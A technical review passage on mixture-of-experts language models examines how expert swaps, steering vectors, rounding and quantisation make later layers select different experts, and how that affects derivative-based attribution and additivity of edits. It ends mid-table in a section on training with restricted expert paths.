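Replacing an expert can change a model's answer because the new expert adds a different output to the residual stream and because later layers may then select different experts. To separate these effects, an experimenter can make the same replacement twice, once with later layers selecting experts as usual and once with their expert sets fixed to those of the original run. Xu and colleagues did this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, though they replaced experts rather than editing hidden states directly.

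### The free and fixed runs

Xu and colleagues made the swaps described earlier in layers 27, 31 and 35 of Qwen and layers 17, 21 and 25 of Gemma, counting from 0. Each of these source layers had 48 possible swaps. To compare free and fixed routing, they drew 16 combinations of two swaps and 16 of three for each of 24 multiple-choice questions. All the free-versus-fixed results below therefore come from edits at two or three layers, and a single swap would probably have smaller effects.

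Xu and colleagues measured how each combination changed the model's preference between two answers. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, or logit. They took the logit of the reference answer minus that of its strongest competitor, and kept the same two tokens in every run. When later routing was free to change, the average size of the change in this difference was 0.108 in Qwen and 0.401 in Gemma. Changes of these sizes shift the odds between the two answers by about 11% and 49%, respectively.

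The fixed-routing runs used the same swaps. All other later layers were made to use the experts they had selected in the original run, but they recomputed those experts' gate weights from their new scores. Attention, normalisation and the experts' outputs also responded normally. The two versions of a run differed only in whether the later layers could change which experts they used.

### How many layers could have changed

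At least one other later layer changed its expert set in 91.5% of Qwen's free runs and 83.5% of Gemma's. The average number of changed layers was 3.18 for Qwen and 2.27 for Gemma. These averages are easier to judge when compared with the number of layers that could have changed.

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 40 layers, and Qwen describes each as having a set of experts. Gemma-4-26B-A4B has 30 layers, according to *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (Tian, Xu and Li, 2026). In Qwen, 12 layers follow the first source layer, layer 27. Xu and colleagues assigned the experts at source layers 31 and 35 in every run, even when they made no swap there, so ten layers remain. In Gemma, 12 layers follow the first source layer, layer 17, and excluding source layers 21 and 25 also leaves ten. A pair of swaps that omits the first source layer leaves only seven.

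Half the combinations had three swaps, which always left ten layers that could change, so the average across all combinations must be between 8.5 and 10. On average, about 32–37% of these layers changed their expert sets in Qwen and about 23–27% in Gemma. This difference may be partly because Qwen chooses from 256 experts per layer and Gemma from 128, since Xin found that near-ties become more common as the number of experts grows. But the two models also differ in many other ways.

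### Predicting the effect from derivatives

Xu and colleagues then tested whether derivatives could predict the effect of each combination. They adapted a method from Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, which estimates the effect of changing an activation without making the full change. Let f(t) be the difference between the two answers' logits when the source layers output a blend, with a share t from the replacement experts and 1 − t from the original ones. The true effect is f(1) − f(0). The method divides the path into K equal steps and uses the slope and curvature at the start of each:

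```
predicted effect = Σ_{j=0}^{K−1} [ f′(j/K) / K + f″(j/K) / (2K²) ]
```

In Llama-3.1-8B, a dense model, Zhang and Wang cut prediction error by up to 82% by using five steps instead of one slope. Xu and colleagues also used five steps. In their free condition, the routers chose experts afresh at each point.

| | Qwen, free | Qwen, fixed | Gemma, free | Gemma, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of effect | 0.1078 | 0.0983 | 0.4007 | 0.3718 |
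| Average prediction error | 0.0553 | 0.00025 | 0.1215 | 0.0014 |
| Error relative to each question's average effect | 53% | 0.3% | 34% | 0.3% |
| Five strongest combinations found | 63.3% | 100% | 78.3% | 98.3% |

Fixing the later expert sets reduced the prediction error by a factor of about 220 in Qwen and 88 in Gemma, and the error fell on every question. The average effect size was still 91.2% of its free-run value in Qwen and 92.8% in Gemma, so smaller effects alone do not explain the drop in error.

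This is strong evidence that, for swaps of this kind, the later layers respond almost smoothly as long as they keep the same experts. Attention, normalisation, gate weights and expert outputs can all still change in a fixed-routing run, and five sets of derivatives predict their combined effect almost exactly. Most of the error in the free runs is associated with changes in which experts the later layers select.

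Holding later expert choices fixed changed individual effects far more than their average size. For the same combination, the free and fixed effects differed by an average of 0.0583 in Qwen and 0.1233 in Gemma, or about 54% and 31% of the average free effect. The average size of an effect fell by only 0.0095 in Qwen and 0.0289 in Gemma, so rerouting must have strengthened some effects and weakened or reversed others, and these changes largely cancelled out in the averages.

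The average differences between free and fixed effects are also close to the prediction errors in the free runs (0.0583 and 0.0553 in Qwen, 0.1233 and 0.1215 in Gemma). We would expect this if the derivatives mostly predicted what the swap would do without later rerouting.

### Why the results do not give rerouting's share of an effect

The 91.2% figure for Qwen is a ratio of two averages, so it does not show that rerouting causes the other 8.8% of the effect. Xu and colleagues warn against reading it as the share of the effect that passes through routing. Suppose two swaps have effects of 0.20 and 0.02 with free routing, and 0.05 and 0.15 with fixed routing. The average size falls from 0.11 to 0.10, so the fixed runs retain 91% of it. But the individual effects changed by 0.15 and 0.13, which is more than either average.

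Derivatives predict the intervention's effect far better when the later layers' expert sets are fixed than when they can change. The fall in prediction error doesn't measure the share due to rerouting, because fixing the expert sets also changes the effect being predicted.

Even for one swap, the share may depend on how the experimenter calculates it. The table gives an invented example with four runs. The third run uses the original experts in the source layer but forces later layers to use the expert sets from the edited run in which routing was free.

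| Swap in the source layer | Later expert sets | Change in the answer-score difference |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0 |
| Yes | Original | 0.20 |
| No | From the edited run | 0.25 |
| Yes | From the edited run | 0.30 |

The full effect of the swap is 0.30. Changing the later expert sets adds 0.10, a third of the total, if the swap is already in place, and 0.25, or five-sixths, if it is not. The shares differ because the later experts process different inputs with and without the swap. If the effect with fixed routing were 0.40 and the full effect were still 0.30, rerouting would have reduced the effect and its share would be negative.

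Xu and colleagues' comparison corresponds to the second and fourth rows. The difference between those rows is how much the effect of the swap changes when later layers can reselect their experts. It includes everything that follows from a new selection, such as the smooth response of still later layers to the new expert's output. It excludes changes in gate weights that would have happened anyway, because those also occur in the fixed run.

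### Why more derivative samples did not help

Adding sample points doesn't fix the error that an expert swap causes in a derivative estimate, though it does fix the error that can arise when a curve bends sharply between two points. As an artificial example, suppose f has a slope of 0.2 on both sides of t = 0.6, where a later layer swaps an expert and f jumps up by 0.1. The estimated effect is 0.2 with 5, 20 or 1,000 samples, but the true effect is 0.3. The missing 0.1 is one of the jumps in the smooth-plus-jumps identity given earlier.

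Zhang and Wang's guarantee assumes there are no such jumps. It requires the output to be twice differentiable along the whole path, with curvature that changes at a limited rate. The maximum error is then proportional to 1/K², so going from five steps to 20 should reduce it sixteenfold. Top-k selection doesn't meet the smoothness condition, although Zhang and Wang argue that standard transformer components such as softmax and normalisation do in normal use.

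Xu and colleagues tried both numbers of steps on eight combinations per question, with later routing free to change. The error fell by 0.02% in Qwen (from 0.05692 to 0.05691) and by 1.5% in Gemma (from 0.11515 to 0.11344), so too few samples can't have been the main problem.

Nguyen's OLMoE test, described earlier, supports the same conclusion. At 200 steps, fixing the experts gave the smaller error on 57 of 60 questions. Pilot runs on Qwen1.5-MoE and Mixtral-8x7B showed the same general pattern. But OLMoE's median error with fixed experts was still 17%, far larger than the 0.3% average in Xu and colleagues' models. Nguyen started from an input unlike any real text and ran the model at 16-bit precision. Xu and colleagues changed the output of only two or three layers at one token and used 32-bit precision. The response to a large edit may be hard to predict even without rerouting.

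### A predictor that includes rerouting

Xu and colleagues' own predictor adds the difference between the recurrence's free and fixed results, described earlier, to a one-step derivative prediction. They do not fit it to measured effects. They tested it on 158 questions, with 13 swaps or combinations per question. Its average error was lower than the five-step derivative method's by 60–63% on Qwen's three question sets and by 22–47% on Gemma's. The smallest improvement was on Gemma's questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where the predictor was more accurate than the five-step method on 36 of the 50.

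The improvement depends on letting the recurrence change which experts are chosen in later layers. For Qwen on questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level knowledge, the recurrence alone had an error of 0.0677 when the later expert sets were fixed and 0.0317 when they could change. With the sets fixed, it was about as accurate as a prediction from a single slope, which had an error of 0.0676.

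The predictor is useful as evidence about the mechanism, but it doesn't save computation. Preparing it took 67 seconds per question for Qwen and 69 for Gemma, and computing the derivatives for 32 combinations took another 44 and 11 seconds, respectively. Running the edited model on all 32 combinations took just over two seconds. The gains were much smaller at 16-bit precision, about 6% for Qwen and 14% for Gemma on the MMLU-Pro questions. Xu and colleagues caution that rounding needs separate treatment, so the 32-bit results may not hold at lower precision.

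### Combining edits in several layers

If the effects of separate swaps added up, an experimenter could measure each swap once and predict the effect of any combination. Xu and colleagues tested this by summing the measured effects of the single swaps in each combination. Each measurement already included the rerouting that the swap caused in later layers.

The sums of measured single effects identified 69.2% of the five strongest combinations in Qwen and 76.7% in Gemma, out of 32 candidates per question, compared with about 16% for random choice. Their average error was 0.0483 in Qwen and 0.0914 in Gemma, or about 45% and 23% of the average effect. The sums were still useful for finding strong combinations, since the five with the largest predicted effects had 90% of the total effect size of the best possible five in Qwen and 94% in Gemma. The full predictor found more of the strongest combinations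 (79.2% in Qwen and 83.3% in Gemma) without using measured single effects.

Expert selection is one reason the separate effects of two swaps may not add up to their combined effect. Suppose an unselected expert in a later layer trails the lowest-scoring selected expert by 0.10 in router score. If each swap closes the gap by 0.06, neither changes the selection alone, but together they bring in the new expert, so the sum leaves out the effect of that change. If each swap closes the gap by 0.12, the new expert comes in whether the swaps are made alone or together, so the sum counts the effect twice.

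Selection may not explain the whole discrepancy, because a swap in layer 27 also changes the inputs to the experts in layers 31 and 35. Repeating the test with the later expert sets fixed would show how well the effects of single swaps add up without rerouting. Comparing that result with the one for free routing would indicate how much rerouting adds to the discrepancy.

Edits to many layers can have large effects even when edits to a few do little. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, Athmaram and colleagues biased routers towards experts that tokens about a chosen concept often use. Biasing one such expert in every layer of a middle band made the concept's words 17–28 times as probable as biasing randomly chosen experts did. Biasing only the few experts shared by the concept's Chinese and English words made them 2–4 times as probable. In a separate test, when the model had selected one such expert without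 any bias, removing it had no reliably greater effect on the concept than removing a comparable expert. They suggest that the model may compensate for one missing expert. If so, adding up the near-zero effects of many single removals could badly underestimate the effect of removing the whole path.

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, report that the effects of steering combine almost additively across layers. Their routers give each token a position in a low-dimensional space and select the experts whose stored positions are most similar to it. Ternovtsii and Bilak steered the model by moving the token's position towards that of a chosen expert, then measured the probability of words in that expert's category.

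| Experts promoted | Effects when promoted separately | Effects when promoted together |
|---|---|---|
| Time words (layer 4) and number words (layer 7) | +567% and +19% | +513% and +18% |
| Time words (layer 4) and place words (layer 4) | +567% and +44% | +41% and +35% |

Each edit kept at least 90% of its effect in the first pair, but the effect on time words almost disappeared in the second. Ternovtsii and Bilak attribute this to the steering method, since moving a token's position changes its similarity to every expert in the same layer.

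The result for different layers is much narrower than a general rule of additivity, because it comes from one pair of experts and each effect concerns a different category of words. Xu and colleagues tested whether effects on a single output add up, whereas this result shows only that the two edits barely interfered with each other. The edit for number words was also weak, and it came in the last of eight layers, so it could not change routing in any later layer.

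The models are also very different. Ternovtsii and Bilak used models with 76–84 million parameters, trained only on Wikipedia text. Each expert reads one direction of the hidden state and writes along one direction, so changing an expert alters the hidden state in a much simpler way than it does in Qwen or Gemma. Ternovtsii and Bilak say that combinations may behave differently in models with billions of parameters. Their finding is compatible with Xu and colleagues', which is better evidence for current large models.

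### What a fixed-routing run can answer

A fixed-routing run shows what an edit would do if later layers had to keep their original experts. Nguyen argues more generally that what an experimenter holds fixed is part of what defines an attribution. Fixing the experts is appropriate for measuring how much of the response is smooth, or for comparing the edit's effect with and without reselection. It would be wrong for predicting the edited model's behavior in normal use, because the routers can then select different experts.

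Fixing the expert choices also makes the model perform a computation that it would not perform by itself. If an edit raises expert 3 above expert 2, the router would select expert 3, but the fixed run sends the changed hidden state to expert 2. This departure from the model's normal behavior is small when the two experts are nearly tied. It is probably small in many of Xu and colleagues' runs, where one swapped expert in each of two or three layers produced only moderate changes in routing.

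A strong steering vector could push all eight of a token's original experts far down a router's ranking. In a model like Qwen3-30B-A3B, where the softmax covers only the selected experts, their gate weights in the fixed run would still sum to one, however low their scores were relative to the other 120. The layer would then apply eight unsuitable experts at full strength. A large difference between the free and fixed runs could come partly from those experts handling unfamiliar inputs, and the experimenter might mistake it for an effect of the experts that the router selected in the free run. Recording where the forced experts rank under the new scores would reveal this problem.

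If a hidden-state edit is made before a layer's router, the experimenter also has to decide whether to fix that layer's expert set. Fixing the expert sets from the edited layer onwards removes all rerouting, while fixing only those of later layers removes just the cascade of rerouting in those layers. Xu and colleagues did not face this choice because they assigned the source layers' experts themselves.

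Both versions work only on text that the original run also processed, because that run provides no expert choices for words that only the edited model generates.

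## Whether routing differences grow or fade with depth

Testing whether rerouting becomes more common from one layer to the next requires a layer-by-layer comparison of two runs in which the routers choose freely. Holding later expert choices fixed only shows how much rerouting changes the output. Most of the available comparisons disturb the model at many layers rather than one, so routing differences that grow with depth do not always mean that the effect of a single edit would grow.

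### A steering vector in Mixtral

Zhang and colleagues added steering vectors to Mixtral-8x7B and measured the cosine distance between each router's scores in the edited and original runs. The distance rose from about 0.001 in the early layers to 0.038 by layer 17, counting layers from 1.

| Layer | 17 | 20 | 24 | 25 | 27 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance | 0.038 | 0.053 | 0.078 | 0.112 | 0.119 | 0.103 | 0.108 | 0.084 | 0.096 |

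Cosine distance exaggerates the rise because, for small angles, it grows with the square of the angle between the two lists of scores. The distance roughly tripled, from 0.038 to 0.119, while the angle grew by just under 80%, from about 16 degrees to about 28.

Zhang and colleagues added a vector at 20 of the 32 layers, so at least four of their edits were in the second half of the network. The jump in distance between layers 24 and 25 may come from a new edit or from a router that is more sensitive to the existing difference. The distance does not always grow with depth, since it fell at layers 28 and 30.

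The earlier one-number model shows why such a curve can't establish that differences grow after one edit. Suppose a difference shrinks by 10% per layer and never causes a swap. The table compares a single edit of size 1 with one edit of size 1 in each of ten successive layers.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One edit, at layer 1 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Ten edits, all in the same direction | 1 | 4.10 | 6.51 | 3.85 |
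| Ten edits, in random directions | 1 | 1.85 | 2.15 | 1.27 |

The combined difference rises for ten layers even though each edit's contribution fades. The Mixtral curve may rise for the same reason, or because each edit's effect grows.

### Hiding the edit from later routers

Zhang and colleagues also tried to keep the original routing. Since removing the router-visible part of a vector protects only the layer where they add it, they corrected the hidden state again at 22 of Mixtral's layers. If h⁰ is the router's input in the original run, h′ its input in the edited run, and the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the router's row space, the corrected input is

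```
h_corrected = h⁰ + (I − Q Qᵀ)(h′ − h⁰)
```

The second term gets a score of zero for every expert, so the router's scores match those of the original run. With both steps, the cosine distance was below 0.00001 in 12 of the last 16 layers. The largest value was 0.004, at layer 25, where the plain vector had produced 0.112. The correction removes any visible difference regardless of its size, so these small values don't show that the drift would have faded by itself.

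Across six models, the full procedure raised average accuracy on TruthfulQA from 41.0% in the unedited models to 58.6%. TruthfulQA tests whether a model prefers true answers to common misconceptions. In a test of factual editing, the model preferred the substituted answer to the original, as intended, in 96.3% of cases, up from 16.8%, but its accuracy on neighbouring facts fell from 85.0% to 22.9%. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the projection, because the edited models also have the vector and the later corrections. The loss of neighbouring facts suggests that an edit can have wide side effects even when most rerouting is suppressed.

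### Rounding differences and compressed weights

Rounding also changes hidden states slightly, even without an intervention, so the same model can route the same text to different experts on different machines.

In *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models*, Fuadi, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran OLMoE on an NVIDIA chip and an AMD chip. The model's expert choices on the two chips agreed 99.5% of the time in the first of its 16 layers.

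Disagreement can increase with depth even if no single difference grows, because every layer adds new rounding errors. If every layer added a random difference of the same size, and none grew or faded, the total difference after 16 layers would be about four times as large as one layer's contribution. For small differences, the number of changed choices should rise roughly in proportion to the total difference. A steeper rise could mean that later layers amplify the difference, add larger rounding errors, or have less stable routers.

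One test by Fuadi and colleagues is evidence against strong amplification of routing differences with depth. They ran the model on the AMD chip at 32-bit precision and kept the NVIDIA reference at 16 bits. Agreement on expert choices fell in every layer. In the first layer it fell to 92.9%, which means about 14 times as many choices differed. But the mean squared difference between the two chips' output scores rose by only 10.7%, and the KL divergence between their next-token probabilities fell by 3.8%. If early routing differences grew steadily through the network, 14 times as many of them should have pushed the outputs much further apart. Higher precision also changes the rounding in later layers, which may have offset part of the increase.

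Rounding causes practical problems in reinforcement learning, where an inference engine usually generates text and a separate training engine recomputes each token's probability. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, compared two such engines on Qwen3-30B-A3B, using its answers to 2,048 maths problems. About 10% of routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer.

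If the changes were independent across the 48 layers, about 99.4% of tokens would have at least one change. The observed share is lower, which means that changes cluster on certain tokens. A routing cascade would produce such clusters because one swap makes later swaps more likely, but they could also arise without a cascade if some tokens have small score margins in many layers.

Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, causes much larger differences. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compared a 4-bit version of Qwen3-30B-A3B with the uncompressed model. The routers kept their original weights, so any change in routing came from altered hidden states. On average, 31% of tokens had a different top-ranked expert and 87% had at least one change among their eight experts.

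The share with a different top-ranked expert ranged from 22% to 40% across layers, with no steady rise or fall. This is evidence against runaway growth, since the share could have risen much further. However, the compressed weights introduce new errors in every layer, so the share could stay level even if each error faded quickly. For example, in the one-number model, a difference that loses 10% per layer and gains 1 from each layer settles at 10.

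### One change at one layer

Zhu (2026), in *From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence*, tested an intervention much closer to a single hidden-state edit. The model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, has 43 layers, numbered from 0, and selects six experts per token in addition to one shared expert. For one token, Zhu changed only how layer 5 added up the outputs of its six selected experts. The experts, their gate weights and their individual outputs stayed the same, and all later layers ran without intervention.

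When the sum was rounded to 16 bits after each addition, the 720 possible orders gave 360 different hidden states, all different from the original. These states led to only 11 different eight-token continuations, so most of the numerical differences between them had no effect on the text within eight tokens.

Zhu then took one of the 360 altered states, subtracted the original state and added the difference to an otherwise unchanged run. No component of this edit was larger than 0.002. All the later hidden states that Zhu recorded, and all 344 expert selections over eight tokens, exactly matched those in the run with the altered sum. This confirms in a large model that changing a layer's expert output has the same later effects as the equivalent hidden-state edit.

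After the model had processed the token through all its layers, the attention data it stored for later tokens still differed from the original run's in layers 6 to 42. This shows that even a very small edit can leave a trace through to the last layer, but it does not show that the edit changed any expert choices along the way. Zhu did not compare later routing with the original run when testing the 360 states.

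An expert swap did occur in a separate run that altered sums in every layer. At layer 3, the sixth and seventh experts' scores were only 0.0034 apart. The scores moved by up to 0.0145, and one of the six selected experts changed. The first four generated tokens stayed the same, and the fifth differed ("pen" instead of "fold"). Zhu cautions that we can't tell whether the swap caused the new word without a run that keeps the original experts.

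A change at one layer can also take time to affect the text. For each of 50 prompts, Zhu used the order of addition that changed the layer-5 state most. The text had diverged from the original for 12 prompts within 8 tokens, 24 within 16 and 36 within 32. The stored attention data can carry a difference forward until two possible next words are nearly tied. This could happen without any expert swap. Because Zhu chose the largest available difference each time, typical rounding would probably change the text less often.

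### When changed experts change the output

Many expert choices can change while the output changes only slightly. In Fuadi and colleagues' comparison, the KL divergence between next-token probabilities on the two chips was 0.00019 for OLMoE and 0.0017 for Qwen1.5-MoE, both mixture-of-experts models. For the dense models, it was 0.00022 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.0071 for Jais 8B. The mixture-of-experts models were therefore not consistently more sensitive to the change of chip.

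Ma and colleagues found a clearer effect of routing by making the training engine use the inference engine's expert sets, a method they call rollout routing replay. The training engine still computed the gate weights from its own scores. Replay lowered the KL divergence between the engines from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the 0.00064 of a dense Qwen model. Changed expert sets therefore accounted for about half of the original divergence. However, replay removes both the expert swaps that rounding newly causes in each layer and those that result from changes in earlier layers, so this result doesn't separate their effects.

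*Relax* (2026) reports that the same method on the same model reduced the mismatch between engines by about 38%. In its experiments, reward during training followed the same curve with and without replay, but Ma and colleagues found that replay prevented training from collapsing. Even when rerouting measurably changes token probabilities, its effect on the final result may depend on the training setup.

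Evidence from generated text is weaker. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran the same prompt alongside different groups of requests, which changes the rounding. In the first test, Qwen3-30B-A3B produced four different completions and the dense Qwen3-8B produced two. In five more runs of the test, the counts were two and one, respectively.

In *EAC-MoE*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of different expert choices from the effect of less precise weights. They recorded the expert choices and their scores in an original model and a 3-bit version, then forced each model to use the other's. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

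| Weights | Expert choices from | Mixtral-8x7B | DeepSeek-MoE-16B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original model | 3.84 | 6.51 |
| Original | 3-bit model | 4.17 | 6.76 |
| 3-bit | Original model | 4.21 | 6.81 |
| 3-bit | 3-bit model | 4.65 | 7.17 |

Using the 3-bit model's expert choices raised the original model's perplexity by 8.6% in Mixtral and 3.8% in DeepSeek, almost as much as the less precise weights did. Rerouting in many layers at once can therefore make a model's predictions noticeably worse. Some of the increase may come from different gate weights rather than different experts, since these runs also used the 3-bit model's scores. The researchers also recalibrated the routers one layer at a time to stop routing errors from building up, but this doesn't show that a single error would build up by itself.

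### Why one swap may have little effect

In DeepSeek-MoE-16B, which selects six of 64 experts, 95.9% of the experts that were no longer selected after 2-bit compression still ranked in the top 16. Many swaps therefore involve experts near the cut-off. Small gate weights and redundancy between experts may both limit the effect of these swaps, as in Li and colleagues' replacement test.

This protection is much weaker in models that select few experts. Mixtral selects only two, so an expert at the boundary can have up to half of the gate weight, which may help explain why Mixtral's perplexity rose more than DeepSeek's. In a model that selects one expert, every swap replaces the layer's entire routed output. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes such a model and says that, of the changes specific to mixture-of-experts models, router replay was the most important for keeping its reinforcement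 learning stable.

Yoon and colleagues provide the best evidence that a trained model can often reach a similar result by a different route. Their single-layer replacements, described earlier, used text in which Qwen3-30B-A3B had correctly solved hard maths problems. For each token, they tried 32 alternative sets of experts, drawn from the 32 highest-scoring, and measured the probability of the token that actually came next.

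Later routers could apparently still choose new experts, since "holding the other layers fixed" seems to mean that Yoon and colleagues made no replacements in other layers. They scored the final predictions rather than the later expert sets.

| Layer with the new route | Tokens whose next word stayed above 90% on average | Gain from the best route on the least certain tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.9% | 11.4 percentage points |
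| 24 | 72.8% | 12.8 points |
| 47 (last) | 78.7% | 20.4 points |

For about three-quarters of tokens, the alternative routes still gave the next word an average probability above 90%, even when the change was made in the first layer, with 47 routers after it. For these tokens, any rerouting in the later layers either faded or had little effect on the prediction. But the model had written this text itself, so most of the words were easy for it to predict.

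On the least certain tokens, where the alternative routes gave the next word an average probability of 50% or less, the best route improved the prediction most at the last layer. Yoon and colleagues suggest that this is because no later router can correct a poor choice there. Such correction would be a form of fading, but the gain measures how much the best of 33 routes helps, not how much a typical swap changes the output. The last layer also acts directly on the prediction, which could increase the gain even if later routers never corrected earlier choices.

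Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, found that models with different routing designs can perform about equally well. They trained small models with five designs, three times each. One design chose 12 experts per token in a single round, and another chose four experts in each of three rounds within the same layer. All 15 runs ended with a perplexity between 33.93 and 34.72. Random routing that never adapted during training reached 35.03.

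This doesn't show that a trained model can switch routes without harm, because each model's experts learned alongside its own routing. Another of their tests, on a trained model with three rounds, suggests that switching does cause harm. Forcing every layer to reuse its first-round experts in the next two rounds raised perplexity by 7.6%, from 34.62 to 37.26, even though the expert sets in successive rounds already had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.97. The test also fixed the gate weights, so the few changed experts may not account for the whole increase. Later layers could still choose their own first-round experts, but Ternovtsii and Bilak did not measure whether routing changes spread from one layer to the next.

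### What each result implies for a single edit

| Evidence | Where the change entered | Implication for one hidden-state edit |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 20 layers | Its effect on later router scores could grow or fade; the rising curve fits both. |
| Fuadi and colleagues | Every layer | Very small differences can be enough to change experts, but early changes need not dominate the output. |
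| Ma and colleagues | Every layer | Some tokens will probably reroute in many layers and others in none. |
| *What Broke & Why* | Every layer | Rerouting need not keep increasing with depth, but it could still persist. |
| *EAC-MoE* | Every layer | Rerouting matters more if the edit triggers it in many layers. |
| Zhu | One layer, one token | A tiny difference can last to the final layer and affect later words, with or without rerouting. |
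| Yoon and colleagues | One layer, one token | The next word often survives a different route, but later expert choices may still change. |
| Ternovtsii and Bilak | Routing design during training | None directly, because the experts adapted to each design. |

The experiments by Zhu and by Yoon and colleagues deserve the most weight here because they changed one token at one layer. Neither provides a curve showing how expert changes vary with depth. An experimenter could produce one by following Yoon and colleagues' procedure and also recording the expert sets in every layer after the replacement. Strong steering vectors would need a separate test because they can change the residual stream far more.

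## Whether tokens settle on stable expert paths

When an edit changes a token's experts in many later layers, the token may have moved onto a stable alternative path. Or the routers may select different experts only for as long as the edit remains in the token's residual stream. The new path is stable only if the token stays on it through unedited layers and after a further small change to its hidden state. None of the experiments described so far tested the effect of such a further change.

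### Staying displaced or returning to a path

The earlier one-number model can represent both cases. In that model, the two runs use different experts whenever they differ by more than 0.5. The table follows a difference of 0.8 for ten layers, subtracts 0.5 as a further disturbance, and continues for ten more layers.

| Each layer multiplies by | Each swap adds | After 10 layers | After subtracting 0.5 | After 10 more layers |
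|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.23 | 1.73 | 2.56 |

In both rows, the edited run uses different experts throughout the first ten layers. In the first row, the edit stays in the residual stream, so the disturbance permanently ends the rerouting. In the second row, the difference would have reached 2.73 without the disturbance, so the later layers have undone about two-thirds of the disturbance. Only the second row is a case of locking, in which states slightly off the path move back towards it.

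Testing this in a real model requires a third run, which repeats the edited run and adds a small random change a few layers after the edit. If the token is locked in, the third run's expert sets should become more like the edited run's with depth. They won't match everywhere, because even slight noise reroutes some tokens near a boundary, as in the *L2R* test. Making the same small change to the original run would therefore show whether the alternative path recovers as well as the original one does. The edit also has to come early enough to leave layers in which to observe a recovery. After an edit at the end of layer 40 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, only seven routers remain.

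### Measuring consistency within one run

Most research on stable paths uses unedited runs and measures whether a token keeps to related experts as it moves through the layers. Each layer numbers its experts separately, so researchers must first match experts between adjacent layers. In *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) count how often tokens use expert i in one layer and expert j in the next. They then pair the experts one to one to maximize the pairs' total count, renumber the second layer to match, and move on to the next layer.

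For example, 100 tokens might choose their top experts in two layers like this:

| | Layer 11, expert 1 | Layer 11, expert 2 | Layer 11, expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 10, expert 1 | 4 | 30 | 6 |
| Layer 10, expert 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Layer 10, expert 3 | 21 | 4 | 5 |

Under the original numbers, only 19 tokens appear to stay with the same expert. The best pairing matches expert 1 with 2, 2 with 3, and 3 with 1. After renumbering, 66 tokens stay with their matched expert. The match only means that the paired experts tend to process the same tokens; they are still separate networks and may do quite different things.

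With matched numbers, three measures become possible:

```
window consistency   average Jaccard similarity of the expert sets
                     in adjacent layers, over a window of layers
run length           number of layers in a row that a token
                     stays with the same matched expert
path entropy         H = − Σ P(path) log2 P(path)
```

Window consistency can be high even if a token ends up with very different experts from the ones it started with. If one of a token's four experts is replaced in every layer, the Jaccard similarity is 0.6 at each step, so window consistency is 0.6 for any window size. After four layers, the token may have none of its original experts left. Run lengths show such changes better. If a token's top matched experts are 5, 5, 5, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5, it has runs of three, two and three layers.

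Path entropy is low when many tokens share a few paths. An entropy of H bits corresponds to 2^H equally common paths, so 10 bits corresponds to 1,024 paths. The measure describes the whole collection of tokens rather than one token, and it doesn't depend on how the experts are numbered.

### Models with shared and independent routers

Gu and colleagues trained two versions of a 24-layer model in which each layer selects four of its 16 experts. In one version, every layer had its own router, as in most models. In the other, each block of four consecutive layers shared one router matrix. Each layer applied that matrix to its own hidden state, so layers in the same block could still make different choices.

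| Measure | Shared routers | Independent routers |
|---|---|---|
| Window consistency | about 79% | about 48% |
| Tokens with the same matched top expert in adjacent layers | 85.6% | 62% |
| Path entropy (top expert only) | 21.14 bits | 22.20 bits |
| Different paths observed | 5.11 million | 6.26 million |
| Perplexity | 12.29 | 12.91 |

If experts were chosen at random, two sets of four from 16 would have a mean Jaccard similarity of 0.16, and the top experts would match about 6% of the time. The independent routers are well above both levels. In an informal derivation, Gu and colleagues treat the choices of adjacent independent routers as almost unrelated, but the measured 62% contradicts this.

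Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization*, observed a similar connection in a small model with ordinary independent routers. A token's expert in layer 7 helped predict its expert in layer 8, even early in training. They strengthened this connection with an extra training objective that rewards high joint probabilities for pairs of experts in adjacent layers. Their stable pathways are regular sequences of experts that unedited tokens follow. They did not test whether a token returns to its sequence after being disturbed.

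Regular sequences can arise without any such return. In a block with a shared router, adjacent layers choose similar experts because they apply the same matrix to a residual stream that changes slowly. An edit to that stream would raise the scores of the same-numbered experts in each of the four layers, apart from differences in normalisation. The token would probably stay rerouted for the whole block, but only because the edit remains in the stream. If the edit were removed halfway through, this mechanism would not keep the token on its new path.

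Gu and colleagues estimated the path entropies from 7.18 million tokens, which limits them to log2(7.18 million), or about 22.8 bits, the value if every token had its own path. The estimate for independent routers is only 0.6 bits below this limit. Any path not unique to one token was followed by at least two, so the path counts imply that at least 74% of tokens with independent routers, and at least 42% with shared routers, followed a complete path that no other token in the sample followed. More tokens would almost certainly raise both entropy estimates, and probably the independent one by more, so the gap of about one bit may understate the real difference.

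Some tokens follow the same 24-layer path, which is evidence of clustering because random routing would almost never produce a repeat. Gu and colleagues also point out that tokens use a tiny fraction of the roughly 10^29 possible paths, but this is weaker evidence, since any sample of seven million tokens would do the same even if the routing were random.

### Training on a few paths

To find out how many paths a model needs, Gu and colleagues paused the training of a model with shared routers after 5,000 of its 400,000 steps and listed its most common paths. They then continued training with routing restricted to the top 10, 100 or 500.

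| Paths allowed | Average accuracy on eight tasks |
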